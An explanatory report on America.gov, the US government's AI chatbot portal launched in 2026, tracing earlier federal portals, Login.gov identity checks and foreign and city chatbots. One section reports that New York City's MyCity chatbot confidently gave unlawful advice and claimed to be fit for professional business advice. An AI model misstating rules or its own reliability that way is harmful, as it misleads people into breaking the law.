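# America.gov: the US government's AI portal for federal services

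## What America.gov is and how people reach federal services online

America.gov is a US federal government website whose main feature is a chatbot that answers typed or spoken questions. President Trump unveiled it on September 29, 2026. Visitors can ask, for example, how to replace a Social Security card or change an address, and the site gives a written answer with links to official pages. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that visitors need no account, that the General Services Administration operates the site and that the National Design Studio built it.

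The General Services Administration (GSA) buys and runs technology that many agencies use, including Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes management and technology policy that agencies have to follow. The National Design Studio is a White House design team led by Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, now US Chief Design Officer. An executive order created it in August 2025 to improve the "usability and aesthetics" of federal services (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). At the America.gov launch, Trump signed another order directing all three bodies to make the site the single online entry point for a range of services. The order also requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*.

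For now, America.gov mostly answers questions and then sends people to the website of the agency that handles the matter. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) called it "mainly a switchboard" in early November for this reason. According to the site's page on coming features, which Scribner quotes, people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals in one place on America.gov by early 2027. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports only that these functions will start to arrive in 2027.

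Passports are a partial exception. On November 13, Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, reported that people seeking a first passport would be able to reach a pilot online application through America.gov. Sanchez (2026), in *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*, reported that the pilot would start on November 16 and be open to certain adults. Applicants may not complete the application on America.gov itself. In an interview that FedScoop covered before the pilot began, Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, described the site as a "doorway" to a system that the State Department hosts. She expected online passport applications to start going live in December 2026 and the "vast majority of Americans" to be able to apply online by the end of 2027.

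### One task, several agencies

In FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026), Gebbia gives changing a name after marriage as an example of what the portal should eventually handle. This ordinary task is awkward because federal agencies keep separate records of a person's name. The Social Security Administration keeps the name that goes with a Social Security number, and the State Department prints a name in a passport. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compares the name on a tax return with Social Security's records, so filing under the new name can cause problems if Social Security still has the old one. A veteran who draws benefits has another record at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A state government issues the driver's license separately.

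Each agency explains its own part on its own website. A newly married person has to work out which agencies to tell, in what order, and with what evidence, and then present the same marriage certificate more than once. The federal government had identified this problem by 2021. MeriTalk's *35 ways the feds aim to improve citizen service*, a summary of an executive order President Biden signed that year, lists name and address changes among the things to fix. The White House's *Putting the Public First* (2021) described a similar burden for the roughly 45 million Americans with student loans, who had to visit several websites, keep several sets of login details, and enter information the government already had.

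The arrangement also costs the government money. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, an August 2026 memorandum to agencies, OMB director Russell Vought wrote that agencies often pay to verify the identity of people whom another agency has already verified, and that they buy confirmation of personal details from commercial vendors when a federal office may hold the official record (Vought, 2026). He added that poor websites push people toward phone calls, office visits and paper, which cost more and are often less secure.

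America.gov is a single website through which people reach services that many agencies run. Trump promised "one front door for every single question" in place of a search through thousands of government sites. Such a site can greatly shorten the search, but it does not by itself merge the agencies' records. A person who needs to notify four agencies may get a clear list of them but still has to notify each one.

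### Information, records and transactions

The more access a website has to agency systems, the more of the remaining work it can take over. It may only offer information, let people sign in to see their own records, or let them complete a transaction. The table shows what each level would mean for the name change.

| Level of service | What the person gets | Data it needs | Identity checks | Links to agency systems |
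|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A list of agencies to tell and the papers each one wants | Public web pages | None | None, apart from reading the agencies' current pages |
| Signed-in access to one's own records | A view of the name that an agency now holds | The person's own file | Sign-in at every visit, and proof of identity beforehand for sensitive records | A secure connection that finds and reads one file |
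| Completed transaction | A corrected record, and a new card or passport | The file, new evidence such as a marriage certificate, and sometimes a payment | The same, plus a check that the evidence is genuine | A connection that delivers the application and reports on its progress |

Information is the easiest service to provide because everyone can see the same pages. Visitors can add their own details, and America.gov encourages this with the line "The more specific you get, the better we answer". The site cannot verify those details. It can list the documents required for a passport application, but it cannot show whether an application sent last month has arrived, because that record is in a State Department file and an anonymous visitor has not proved they are the applicant.

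Some agencies already provide signed-in access on their own websites, such as the IRS with its Individual Online Account. *Transforming Federal Customer Experience and Service Delivery to Rebuild Trust in Government*, a federal page on the commitments in the 2021 order, describes how the IRS was adding secure messages, live chat and a way to save and validate bank details. An agency that offers such an account has to tie it to a single taxpayer's file. A name is a poor way to do this because many people share one and, in the present example, the name is changing. A bad match opens a stranger's tax file, which is more serious than bad information that may send someone to the wrong office.

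Completing a transaction is harder still, because the agency has to receive the application in a form its systems can process, examine the evidence, take any fee, reach a decision and update the record. First passports are an example. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said at the launch that the State Department's website held plenty of information, but "if you actually want to apply, that is where the maze starts". According to IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026), first-time applicants ordinarily have to appear at an acceptance facility such as a post office or a library. The visit is inconvenient, but it allows someone to compare the applicant with the documents. An online process needs a substitute for that comparison, and the administration has chosen Login.gov to verify applicants.

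The agency still makes the decision. Bati said that the White House, the National Design Studio and GSA "don't own" the functions that people will reach through the portal, and that the studio is not "adjudicating passports". An easier application therefore does not shorten the time the agency takes to decide. A group of former government technology leaders raised a related concern in October. According to Robles (2026), in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*, their proposal would go beyond a portal by also changing the systems that determine who qualifies for federal or state benefits and enroll them.

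Gebbia's plan for 2027 would let the newly married person submit documents and track their progress without leaving America.gov. To cover the whole task, one upload of the marriage certificate would have to reach every relevant agency, and each agency would have to accept it as evidence and send back its decision. Most of that work is in the agencies' systems and rules, and a fairly small part is in the chatbot.

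### Authentication and identity proofing

Signed-in access and transactions both depend on two checks, authentication and identity proofing. Authentication confirms that the person signing in holds the existing account, usually because they know the password or can enter a code from their phone. Identity proofing, which Vought's memorandum calls identity verification, confirms that a claimed identity is valid and belongs to the person claiming it. Someone can open an account with an email address and a password and authenticate for years without the agency having any assurance of who they are.

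Proofing usually happens once, near the start. Typically the applicant photographs a driver's license or a similar document, and the service compares the details with official records. Authentication happens at every visit. A thief who has stolen a user's password and phone can get through authentication, however carefully the service proofed that user. But if a thief tries to open a new account in another person's name, only proofing can stop it, because whoever opens the account will be able to authenticate.

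Login.gov performs both checks. The law requires most agencies to offer it as a way to sign in on public websites where people have accounts. Vought adds that agencies must also use Login.gov when a service requires proof of identity, unless it doesn't meet that service's needs. Young people and Americans living abroad may have few official records for Login.gov to compare, so the memorandum lets agencies offer them another way to prove their identity. It also exempts websites that serve only people acting on someone else's behalf, such as an adult child acting for a parent.

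Newly married people who change their names could face a smaller version of the same difficulty. For a few weeks, their driver's license may show one name and their Social Security record another, and a check that compares the two may fail. They would need to know which record to change first, so even a fully online service would have to give good information.

The executive order makes Login.gov the portal's authentication service, but speakers at the launch stressed that nobody had to sign in. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) pointed out the contrast. Both positions can hold if they apply to different levels of service, since people must identify themselves to apply for a passport but not to ask a general question about passports. Bati calls adding Login.gov one of the biggest parts of the project's second phase. She says people will come to America.gov,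 log in, and then find the services available to them.

### How a chatbot writes its answers

Until then, the value of America.gov depends on its answers, which a language model writes. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the estimates. These numbers capture a great deal about language and the world, but they don't store pages that the program can open and read.

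If someone asks what a passport costs, a model that answers from memory, using only those internal numbers, will produce a figure that fits the text it was trained on. The figure may be right, or it may be last year's fee, because fees change after training ends. On a subject that the training text barely covered, the model may produce a plausible figure that never appeared on any official page. The answer reads equally smoothly in every case, and the reader has no source to check.

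A retrieval-based answer adds a search, in which software looks through a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. The software then gives those passages to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. It can also show the reader links to the pages it used. If the State Department changed the fee this morning and the search finds the new page, the answer can include the new fee without anyone retraining the model.

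A statement on America.gov, quoted by Scribner, fits this second method: "Every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources". Gebbia made this less clear at the launch by saying that the AI was "trained specifically on one official source of truth", which sounds more like answering from memory. But Gebbia also said that changes to government websites would be available to the platform immediately, which is possible with a search over current pages but not with training alone.

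Retrieval prevents some errors but not all. The search may return the rules for renewing a passport when the person needs a first one. The official page may be out of date, or two agencies' pages may disagree. Even with the right page, the model may omit a condition, wrongly combine two rules, or fill a gap from its training data. The user may also leave out a necessary detail. Someone who asks how to put a married name in a passport may not mention when the passport was issued, and the correct procedure can depend on that date. Scribner therefore warned that users may still need to check important information against the pages the site cites, which uses up some of the time saved by getting a direct answer.

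## Earlier government portals and chatbots, 2000 to 2025

The US government first tried to bring its services together on one website in 2000. In a June webcast, President Clinton announced FirstGov, a portal to information then spread across at least 20,000 federal websites. Route Fifty's *Clinton calls for single portal to federal sites* (2000) quoted Clinton's promise that people seeking advice on starting a small business or tracking their Social Security benefits could "do it all in one place". FirstGov and the federal projects that followed it became fairly good at gathering information, but none made much progress on letting people track their benefits, which depends on personal records.

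### FirstGov becomes USA.gov

FirstGov opened on September 22, 2000. Its main feature was a search engine that covered 27 million federal web pages, according to the White House's *President Clinton Launches FirstGov* (2000). Eric Brewer, co-founder of the search company Inktomi, developed and donated the engine. Ten days after the launch, GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in *Electronic Government* (2000) that FirstGov had quickly and successfully introduced the first way to search all of the government's web pages. It also asked the portal's board to improve security and to deal with material in the search database that could help attackers.

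FirstGov linked to websites where people could apply for a job, buy stamps or shop in the Smithsonian's catalog, though Nextgov's *FirstGov turns on the juice* (2000) reported that they could do these things "through FirstGov". Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, described the portal accurately at its launch, saying listeners were a few clicks from "websites where you can apply for student loans". Tracking a Social Security benefit was harder because benefit records are private, so the search engine could not read them, and FirstGov had no sign-in to verify users' identities.

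Congress wrote the portal, then called FirstGov, into law with the E-Government Act of 2002, but few people had heard of it. Nextgov's *GSA unveils USA.gov* (2007) reported that only 4 percent of people polled by GSA knew what FirstGov was, and that some guessed it was a bank or a credit union. GSA renamed the site USA.gov in January 2007. More than 600,000 people had typed that address the year before, and 79 percent of respondents in a telephone survey preferred it. The new name made the site easier to find, but people still had to go to the agencies' websites to apply for anything.

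From 2008 to 2011, the State Department used the address America.gov for a multilingual website that presented US policy, society and culture to readers abroad. That site did not offer federal services to Americans, and the 2026 portal shares only its address.

### MyUSA and the search for a shared account

In the 2010s GSA tried to add the account that FirstGov had lacked. 18F, a team of technologists inside GSA, developed the project, called MyUSA, and described it as "your one account for government" (18F, 2015).

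People signed up for MyUSA with an email address or a Google account. They could add a profile with their name, address, date of birth and marital status, and say whether they were, for example, a veteran or a student. When they visited a participating website, MyUSA asked permission to share specific details, which the site could use to fill in a form or narrow a list of benefits. MyUSA also kept task lists, so that someone applying for small-business finance could see which steps remained. The MyUSA team originally planned to let people see every form they had submitted to the government.

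To protect privacy, MyUSA stood between Google and the agency when someone signed in with Google. This kept Google from learning which government service the person was using, and kept the agency from learning whether the person had used Google.

MyUSA was a small project. GSA's *Supporting Statement*, filed to get approval for collecting the data, lists three initial partners: the benefit finder on Benefits.gov, a small-business website called BusinessUSA, and a search for unclaimed money. GSA expected 10,000 people to use the profile in the first year and put the project's cost at about $828,000 for fiscal 2015.

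MyUSA could not have handled most transactions even with more partners, because it had no identity proofing. The email address was the only required field, and nobody checked whether the rest of the profile was true. A false claim to be a veteran does little harm when it is only used to sort a list of benefits, but opening a veteran's file requires verification. Benefits.gov therefore accepted only profile details that did not identify the user.

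18F eventually stopped work on MyUSA. The project's code archive (18F, *MyUSA*) has been read-only since November 2017, with a notice pointing to Login.gov. In *Building a modern shared authentication platform*, Minton (2016) had set out the plan for Login.gov, which drew on an earlier US pilot, Connect.gov, and on the British government's identity service, GOV.UK Verify.

Agencies were wary at first. Federal News Network reported that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had dropped out of the initial pilot, and that three other attempts at shared identity over 15 years had failed or barely started. A source described the withdrawal as a matter of risk versus reward. The first website to use Login.gov, in April 2017, was a recruitment site for Customs and Border Protection. After the agency's Trusted Traveler website joined in October, the number of accounts passed 1.5 million,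 according to U.S. Digital Service's *Improving Government Consumer Identity with Login.gov*. Login.gov gave agencies the identity check that MyUSA had lacked, but people still signed in to separate agency websites to complete their business.

### The digital front door of 2021

GSA's 18F published research on a "Federal Front Door" in February 2016, before President Biden took up the phrase "front door". In December 2021, the White House's *Executive Order on Transforming Federal Customer Experience and Service Delivery* (2021) required GSA to draw up a roadmap for redesigning USA.gov as a front door from which people could "navigate to all Government benefits, services, and programs". The accompanying fact sheet set a target of one to three clicks from the home page.

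Under the order, USA.gov would thus direct people to services, and individual agencies would handle most of the transactions. The State Department, for example, had to build an online passport renewal process that did not require people to mail any documents. The order used weaker wording for tasks that involved several agencies. It "encouraged" OMB, GSA and the Postal Service to work on letting the more than 30 million people who move each year report a new address to the whole government once. The fact sheet also promised that the roughly 2 million people who change their names each year could do so without visiting a Social Security office, signing on paper or handing over original documents.

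GSA rebuilt USA.gov and released a test version in September 2022. It included a tool that let people coping with the death of a loved one enter some details about themselves and get a list of benefits they might qualify for. Nextgov's *GSA unveils new USA.gov websites* (2023) reported that the new site replaced the old one in April 2023. GSA's *2023 HISP CX Action Plan* (2023) said the site would become the federal government's "aggregator" of what people need to find benefit programs. In 2024 the government closed Benefits.gov and two smaller sites and replaced them with a redesigned benefit finder on USA.gov, according to USAGov (2024).

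Letting people complete tasks on USA.gov remained a goal. The site could tell a widow which benefits to claim, but she had to enter her details again to claim them. In Nextgov's *GSA beta tests new 'federal front door'* (2022), Leilani Martínez, the GSA official then in charge of the site, imagined collecting a form there. GSA would have had to transfer the data to the agency that processes the form, and Martínez said that GSA and its partners still needed to work out how.

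### Estonia's answer to the data problem

Estonia solved this problem two decades ago with the kind of identity system a portal needs. Each resident has a national identification number and an identity card with a chip. The card, introduced in 2002, lets the holder sign in to public services and sign documents with legal effect, and there are also versions for phones. Because the state verifies a person's identity before issuing the card, and every agency uses the same number, agencies don't have to match people by name.

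The second component is X-Road, a data exchange system that has run since 2001. Each agency keeps its own records instead of putting them in one central database. When another agency needs a fact and has the legal right to it, the two agencies' systems exchange it in an encrypted, signed and logged message. For example, other agencies can read a person's official name and address from the population register. Estonian law restricts agencies from building separate databases to collect the same data.

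Together these can make some applications unnecessary. When parents register a birth, the Social Insurance Board can see the entry, work out which family benefits they qualify for and offer them. The parents confirm the offer online instead of filling in a claim. The national portal, eesti.ee, is only the visible part of this. It handles some services itself and sends people to agencies' websites for others, with the same sign-in throughout.

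A shared identity system also concentrates risk. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of roughly 750,000 Estonian cards, and the government suspended the cards' digital certificates until holders updated them. The model would be hard to copy in the United States, which lacks the single population register and compulsory identity card that Estonia has for its roughly 1.4 million people. US states also keep many of the relevant records, including marriage records. Login.gov can provide part of the card's function, but America.gov would still need some equivalent of X-Road for the newly married person to report a new name only once.

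### Emma and MyCity

Government chatbots developed largely apart from this work. Most explain rules and do not access personal records, so they could spread without shared identity or data exchange. One of the best known in the US is Emma, which USCIS introduced on its website in December 2015. The agency named it after Emma Lazarus, whose poem appears at the Statue of Liberty.

Emma, the USCIS chatbot, answers questions about immigration in English and Spanish. It was released seven years before ChatGPT and was designed to match a visitor's question to an answer that staff had prepared, then suggest a relevant page. A chatbot of this kind can pick the wrong answer but cannot make up a rule. Its weakness is that it cannot answer questions staff did not anticipate. Emma was still on the USCIS website in 2025.

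New York City's chatbot used a language model, and its errors were more serious. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in fall 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to put all city services on one portal. The Mayor's Office said in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use in NYC* (2023) that business owners would get "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services.

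The news organization The Markup tested the bot in March 2024 by asking questions that a landlord or business owner might have. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* described answers that would have led people to break the law. The bot said that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, that a restaurant could refuse cash, and that employers could take workers' tips. It also suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices, and it made similar errors in other languages. In a separate test by Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, the bot said it was legal to lock out a tenant.

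The bot's answers also varied. It once told a reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. The test showed that the bot got basic and consequential rules wrong, often without giving a link to check the answer against. The Markup published examples but did not calculate an error rate, so the test cannot show how often ordinary users were misled.

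Within days, city officials added stronger warnings telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Adams said the city would fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

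Nearly two years later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the bot was still unreliable. When auditors asked how to dispose of business trash, the bot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Small changes in wording, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the response. City staff had reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23.

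The city replied that the bot was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors objected that the city had based this figure on the prompts its system recorded, not on all the questions people asked. Using all the questions, they calculated an accuracy of between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71 percent dissatisfaction, while the city said that negative feedback was about 2.25 percent of all responses. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy, because people who get a bad answer may be more likely to leave a rating, and people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

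MyCity as a whole had cost more than $100 million by October 2025. The auditors found that it mostly sent users to existing city websites. The main exception was childcare, where parents could apply online, upload documents and track their applications. But 46 percent of 140,760 childcare applications were ineligible, and the auditors suggested that the form warn people whose income or child's age appeared to rule them out. The city answered that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social services agencies, and it rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations.

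Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had taken it down by February 4.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government took longer to release its chatbot and published much more about how it performed. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the national website GOV.UK, began testing GOV.UK Chat in 2023. The chatbot answers questions using text it retrieves from GOV.UK pages.

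GDS first tested the system internally, partly by having civil servants try to make it misbehave. It then tried the system with a dozen users and, in late 2023, invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that nearly 70 percent of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful, and just under 65 percent were satisfied. Experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than GDS wanted for GOV.UK. In a few cases, the system presented false information as fact. Some pages were too long for it to process.

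Some users trusted the chatbot because it was on GOV.UK. According to the Government Digital Service (GDS) post *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), some believed that an answer based on GOV.UK information could not be wrong, or that they would notice any error. In response, GDS told new users that the system could state incorrect information confidently. America.gov's assurance that every answer comes from official websites could lead users to make the same mistake.

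Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service (GDS) began the first on the web in November 2024, for people who use GOV.UK to run a business (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Its 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. Researchers scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand and watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each. In the second pilot, 641 people asked the chatbot 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK phone app over four weeks. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that fell within the chatbot's scope.

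The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) put the chatbot's accuracy at 90 percent, up from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools scored answers as accurate only if they met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the failed answers covered only part of a question. GDS credited the improvement to its own data scientists and better language models. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude models.

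GOV.UK Chat declines to answer when its confidence is low, and it answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy rate covers only the answers it gave, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer. Declining is usually safer than guessing, but the person still has to look elsewhere. Some people in the web pilot had received no answer, so GDS changed the system to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and it reached the 88 percent after that change.

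Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster ones. All 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into producing inappropriate or harmful responses failed. In the app pilot, 73 percent of survey respondents found it useful and 64 percent were satisfied, close to the 2023 results even though accuracy had improved. The pilot survey had only 45 responses, so it is weak evidence. GDS said that GOV.UK Chat scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants, but did not give the scores.

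GDS made the chatbot available to all users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it on May 14. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the chatbot was performing as well as it had in the pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). At launch it was not available on the GOV.UK website, so people without a smartphone could not use it. It also had no access to personal records, although some pilot users had wanted to speak to an adviser who did. GDS plans to let the chatbot transfer users to departments' support staff and is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users.

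### What is new about America.gov

The table compares these systems with America.gov as it stood in early December 2026. The accuracy figures come from different questions and scoring rules, so they cannot be used to rank the chatbots.

| System | Scope | Kind of answer | Sign-in | Transactions | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstGov, later USA.gov | Whole federal government | Search results, guides and a benefit finder | None needed | Links to agency websites | Not applicable |
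| MyUSA | Three partner websites at first | Task lists and a saved profile | Email or Google, without identity proofing | Could help fill in partners' forms | Not applicable |
| Emma | US immigration | Answers prepared by staff | None for general questions | Links to agency pages | No comparable figure |
| MyCity chatbot | New York City business rules, later other city services | Written by a language model from city pages | None for the chatbot | None in the chatbot; childcare applications elsewhere on the portal | Over 95% according to the city, 84.8–92.7% according to auditors |
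| GOV.UK Chat | Guidance on GOV.UK | Retrieval-based, with links | Available through the GOV.UK app; no access to personal records | None | 90%, measured by GDS |
| Estonia's eesti.ee | National public services | Personal records, forms and guidance | National identity card or phone equivalent | Yes, on the portal or agency websites | Not applicable |
| America.gov | Whole federal government | Retrieval-based, with links | None for questions; Login.gov planned | Links to agency systems, including a passport pilot | Early tests only |

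Much of America.gov has a precedent. In 2000, FirstGov offered one site for the whole government and sent people elsewhere to apply, as America.gov still mostly does. MyUSA had a version of the account that America.gov plans to offer, which would save users' progress. The Biden administration had already promised to simplify name changes. America.gov answers questions in much the same way as GOV.UK Chat, which became available to the public six months earlier.

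The chatbot is still a real change for the federal government. America.gov writes answers to individual questions and can draw on many agencies' pages, whereas USA.gov gives people pages to read and Emma covers one agency's subject. Anyone with a web browser can use America.gov, which was not true of GOV.UK Chat at its launch.

The order behind the site is also new. Biden's order asked GSA for a roadmap and left USA.gov to win agencies' cooperation on shared services. Trump's order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov, and Login.gov can already verify identities. Together, these give the portal a better chance of handling transactions than its predecessors had. Each service still needs a technical answer to Martínez's question about how to get the data from the portal to the right agency.

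## How the portal was prepared, August 2025 to September 2026

The National Design Studio had existed for 13 months when America.gov opened. Trump created the studio on August 21, 2025, with an executive order that did not mention a portal or a chatbot. The White House's *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design* (2025) announced "America by Design", an effort to improve the look and usability of federal services online and in government buildings.

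### The August 2025 design order

The order left most of the work to agencies. Agency heads had to consult the Chief Design Officer, start with the websites and buildings that most affect people's everyday lives, and produce "initial results" by July 4, 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. The order did not define initial results, so an agency could have met the deadline with a few redesigned pages.

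GSA also had to update the US Web Design System, a shared set of page components and style rules for federal websites. A 2018 law already required agencies to use the system, but the White House fact sheet published with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Improves our Nation Through Better Design*, estimated that less than 20 percent of about 26,000 federal websites used its code. The fact sheet also classed 45 percent of federal sites as not mobile friendly.

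The order let the studio advise agencies and help them recruit designers, but not impose a design on them. Its influence came from its place in the White House, where its administrator reports to the chief of staff's office. Part of the studio is a "temporary organization" that can take on volunteers and must close after three years. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had a similar structure.

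Gebbia came to the studio from DOGE. Musk invited him to meet the team in January 2025, and he stayed to work on the retirement system for federal employees, according to Arena Magazine's *Designing America*, a sympathetic profile. Other agencies then asked for similar help. By his own count, Gebbia pitched a permanent design team to cabinet secretaries and agency heads at least 20 times before he reached Trump. His model was a 1972 program in which President Nixon paired agencies with leading designers. As Chief Design Officer, Gebbia recruits staff and works with agencies on their redesigns. Government Executive's *New White House design team aims for ‘delightful’ websites* (2026) reported that the White House would not say who held the separate post of administrator.

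### The designers who had left

The administration had recently dismissed many of the government's designers. In February 2025, about 20 lost their jobs at the US Digital Service, which had become the US DOGE Service, according to a former engineer's estimate in Route Fifty's *Trump signs order calling for improved government design*. In March 2025, GSA closed 18F, its team behind MyUSA, calling it "non-essential", the news organization NOTUS reported in December. 18F had more than 30 designers in mid-2023. The two teams had created the US Web Design System, which the order now required GSA to update.

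Critics saw the studio as a poor replacement. Ashleigh Axios, a creative director in the Obama administration, told Government Executive that people who burn down a landscape can stand alone in it, but this "doesn’t mean that there was nothing that came before". Rachael Dietkus, a former US Digital Service designer, said people often turn to the government after a disaster or a job loss, so earlier designers had tried to make its websites clear and easy to recognize as official. She thought the studio was aiming for individuality instead.

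The administration argued that the old arrangements had not worked. The order said the government had "lagged behind in usability and aesthetics" while spending heavily to maintain old systems. Matt Lira, who worked on innovation in Trump's first White House, said the layoffs were not Gebbia's decision. He praised Gebbia for consulting career officials about the retirement project and hoped the studio would more than make up for the lost staff.

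Both sides are partly right. 18F and the US Digital Service had the experience, but by mid-2023 only 30 percent of government websites used their design system. The studio had the president's support, but in December 2025 it employed no more than a handful of people. A former 18F employee doubted that one design chief could work with every agency within a year. By September 2026 the studio had a few dozen staff, according to Arena Magazine.

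### TrumpRx, Trump Accounts and federal retirement

The studio had launched just over ten websites by February 2026, most of them promoting White House priorities. One, TrumpRx, lists discounted cash prices for prescription drugs and shows how to buy them from a manufacturer or pharmacy. Others presented new dietary guidelines, an AI research program at the Department of Energy, and the "Gold Card", a $1 million route to permanent residency.

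The studio later worked on Trump Accounts, a Treasury program of investment accounts for children that includes a $1,000 federal contribution for eligible children born from 2025 through 2028. The studio operates the program's public website, according to the program's *Accessibility Policy*. It also worked with Robinhood, the program's broker, on the system families use to manage the accounts. The studio could start from scratch on these projects, but America.gov has to work with services that agencies have run for decades.

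The retirement site of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is a closer comparison. Nearly 100,000 federal employees apply to retire each year. Their applications used to travel on paper through personnel offices and payroll providers to a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania, where hundreds of employees processed them. Gebbia's team helped put the application online before the studio existed. According to Gebbia, former Airbnb engineers did this in six months (Sataua, 2026, *How Airbnb cofounder and US Design Chief Joe Gebbia fixed a $100 million…*).

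The headline, which says the work cost $1.5 million and solved a problem worth $100 million, overstates what the team had fixed. The effort to build an online application had been under way for years, and the new portal digitized only the "front-end" of the process, Government Executive reported. In February 2026 the retirement system still relied on paper records in the mine. An online form saves applicants and personnel offices some work, but OPM still has to check each person's service record and calculate the pension.

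Published assessments of the studio's sites have mostly examined accessibility and code. Chris Hinds of the consultancy Equalize Digital reviewed three early sites for NOTUS and found text with too little contrast and pages without the proper heading structure that people with impaired vision need to navigate. He wrote that none came "close to meeting" the federal accessibility standard. Anna Cook, an accessibility specialist, examined the code of the site for America by Design and found what appeared to be heavy use of unedited AI output. Several sites made visitors download multiple megabytes to see one page, which is slow and expensive on an old phone with limited data. An apparently AI-generated picture on TrumpRx showed a child with six toes running toward an American flag without stars.

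The studio corrected some of these faults. When a designer pointed out accessibility problems on TrumpRx in February, Edward Coristine, who leads the studio's engineers, posted fixes the same day. By then a few of the sites still failed automated accessibility tests, while others had almost no errors. An administration official said the team followed standard accessibility procedures and fixed problems "very quickly". Nearly half of all federal websites have accessibility failings, so the studio's early work was not unusually bad by that measure, but its sites were new, so old code could not explain the faults. The reviewers did not test whether people could complete a task faster.

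Gebbia told Arena Magazine that replacing a Social Security card online takes at least 87 clicks, and that an unpublished studio prototype needed 12. The studio has experimented with using AI to redesign entire websites so that it can make similar changes across the government. In September 2026 an AI engineer from the Treasury replaced the head of the US Web Design System (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s web design system head replaced with Treasury AI engineer*). Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, doubted that the main obstacle was technical. He said every government site has its own technology, contractor and "one person who has the password".

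### The ten billion hours

On its website, the National Design Studio claims that Americans lose more than ten billion hours a year dealing with their government, "waiting, searching, repeating, timing out, starting over". The claim links to a Biden administration report, the Office of Management and Budget's *Information Collection Budget of the United States Government 2018-2021* (2023), which adds up agencies' estimates of the time the public spends on federal paperwork. The total was 11.6 billion hours in fiscal 2020 and 9.97 billion in fiscal 2021, the latest year covered, which is slightly below the studio's figure.

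The estimates cover the work of giving information to the government or keeping it on the government's behalf. That includes reading instructions, searching for records, setting up the necessary technology, and completing and sending a form. Businesses and other organizations do much of this work. The legal definition does not list time spent on hold or waiting for a decision, and the report does not separate the hours people lose to badly designed websites.

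Taxes make up most of the total. The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, accounts for 6.2 billion hours, or 63 percent. The Social Security Administration and the State Department, which issue the Social Security cards and passports often cited as examples of what the portal could simplify, together account for about 193 million hours, or 2 percent.

These estimates are also rough. Treasury cut its estimate by about two billion hours in fiscal 2021, mainly by recalculating how long businesses spend on their taxes. Without that change, the government-wide total would have risen. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) found that the agencies it reviewed generally based their estimates on existing data, such as figures from earlier years, although the IRS reported collecting original data.

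Ten billion hours is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the time federal paperwork takes, but a poor guide to how much time a better website could save. A business would still have to keep accounts and work out its taxes even if every federal site were excellent. But a portal could also save people time on hold, which the figure leaves out.

### The August 2026 policy on Login.gov

On August 31, 2026, four weeks before the launch, Vought's memorandum made Login.gov the "universal sign-on" for federal services. It applies to agencies' public websites where individuals sign in on their own behalf, and it sets these deadlines:

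| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2026 | Give OMB a list of their public websites that have a sign-in |
| April 28, 2027 | Assess the identity risks of these services and decide how strict the checks should be |
| August 31, 2027 | Offer Login.gov on covered websites of "high impact" services, a label OMB gives to major public services |
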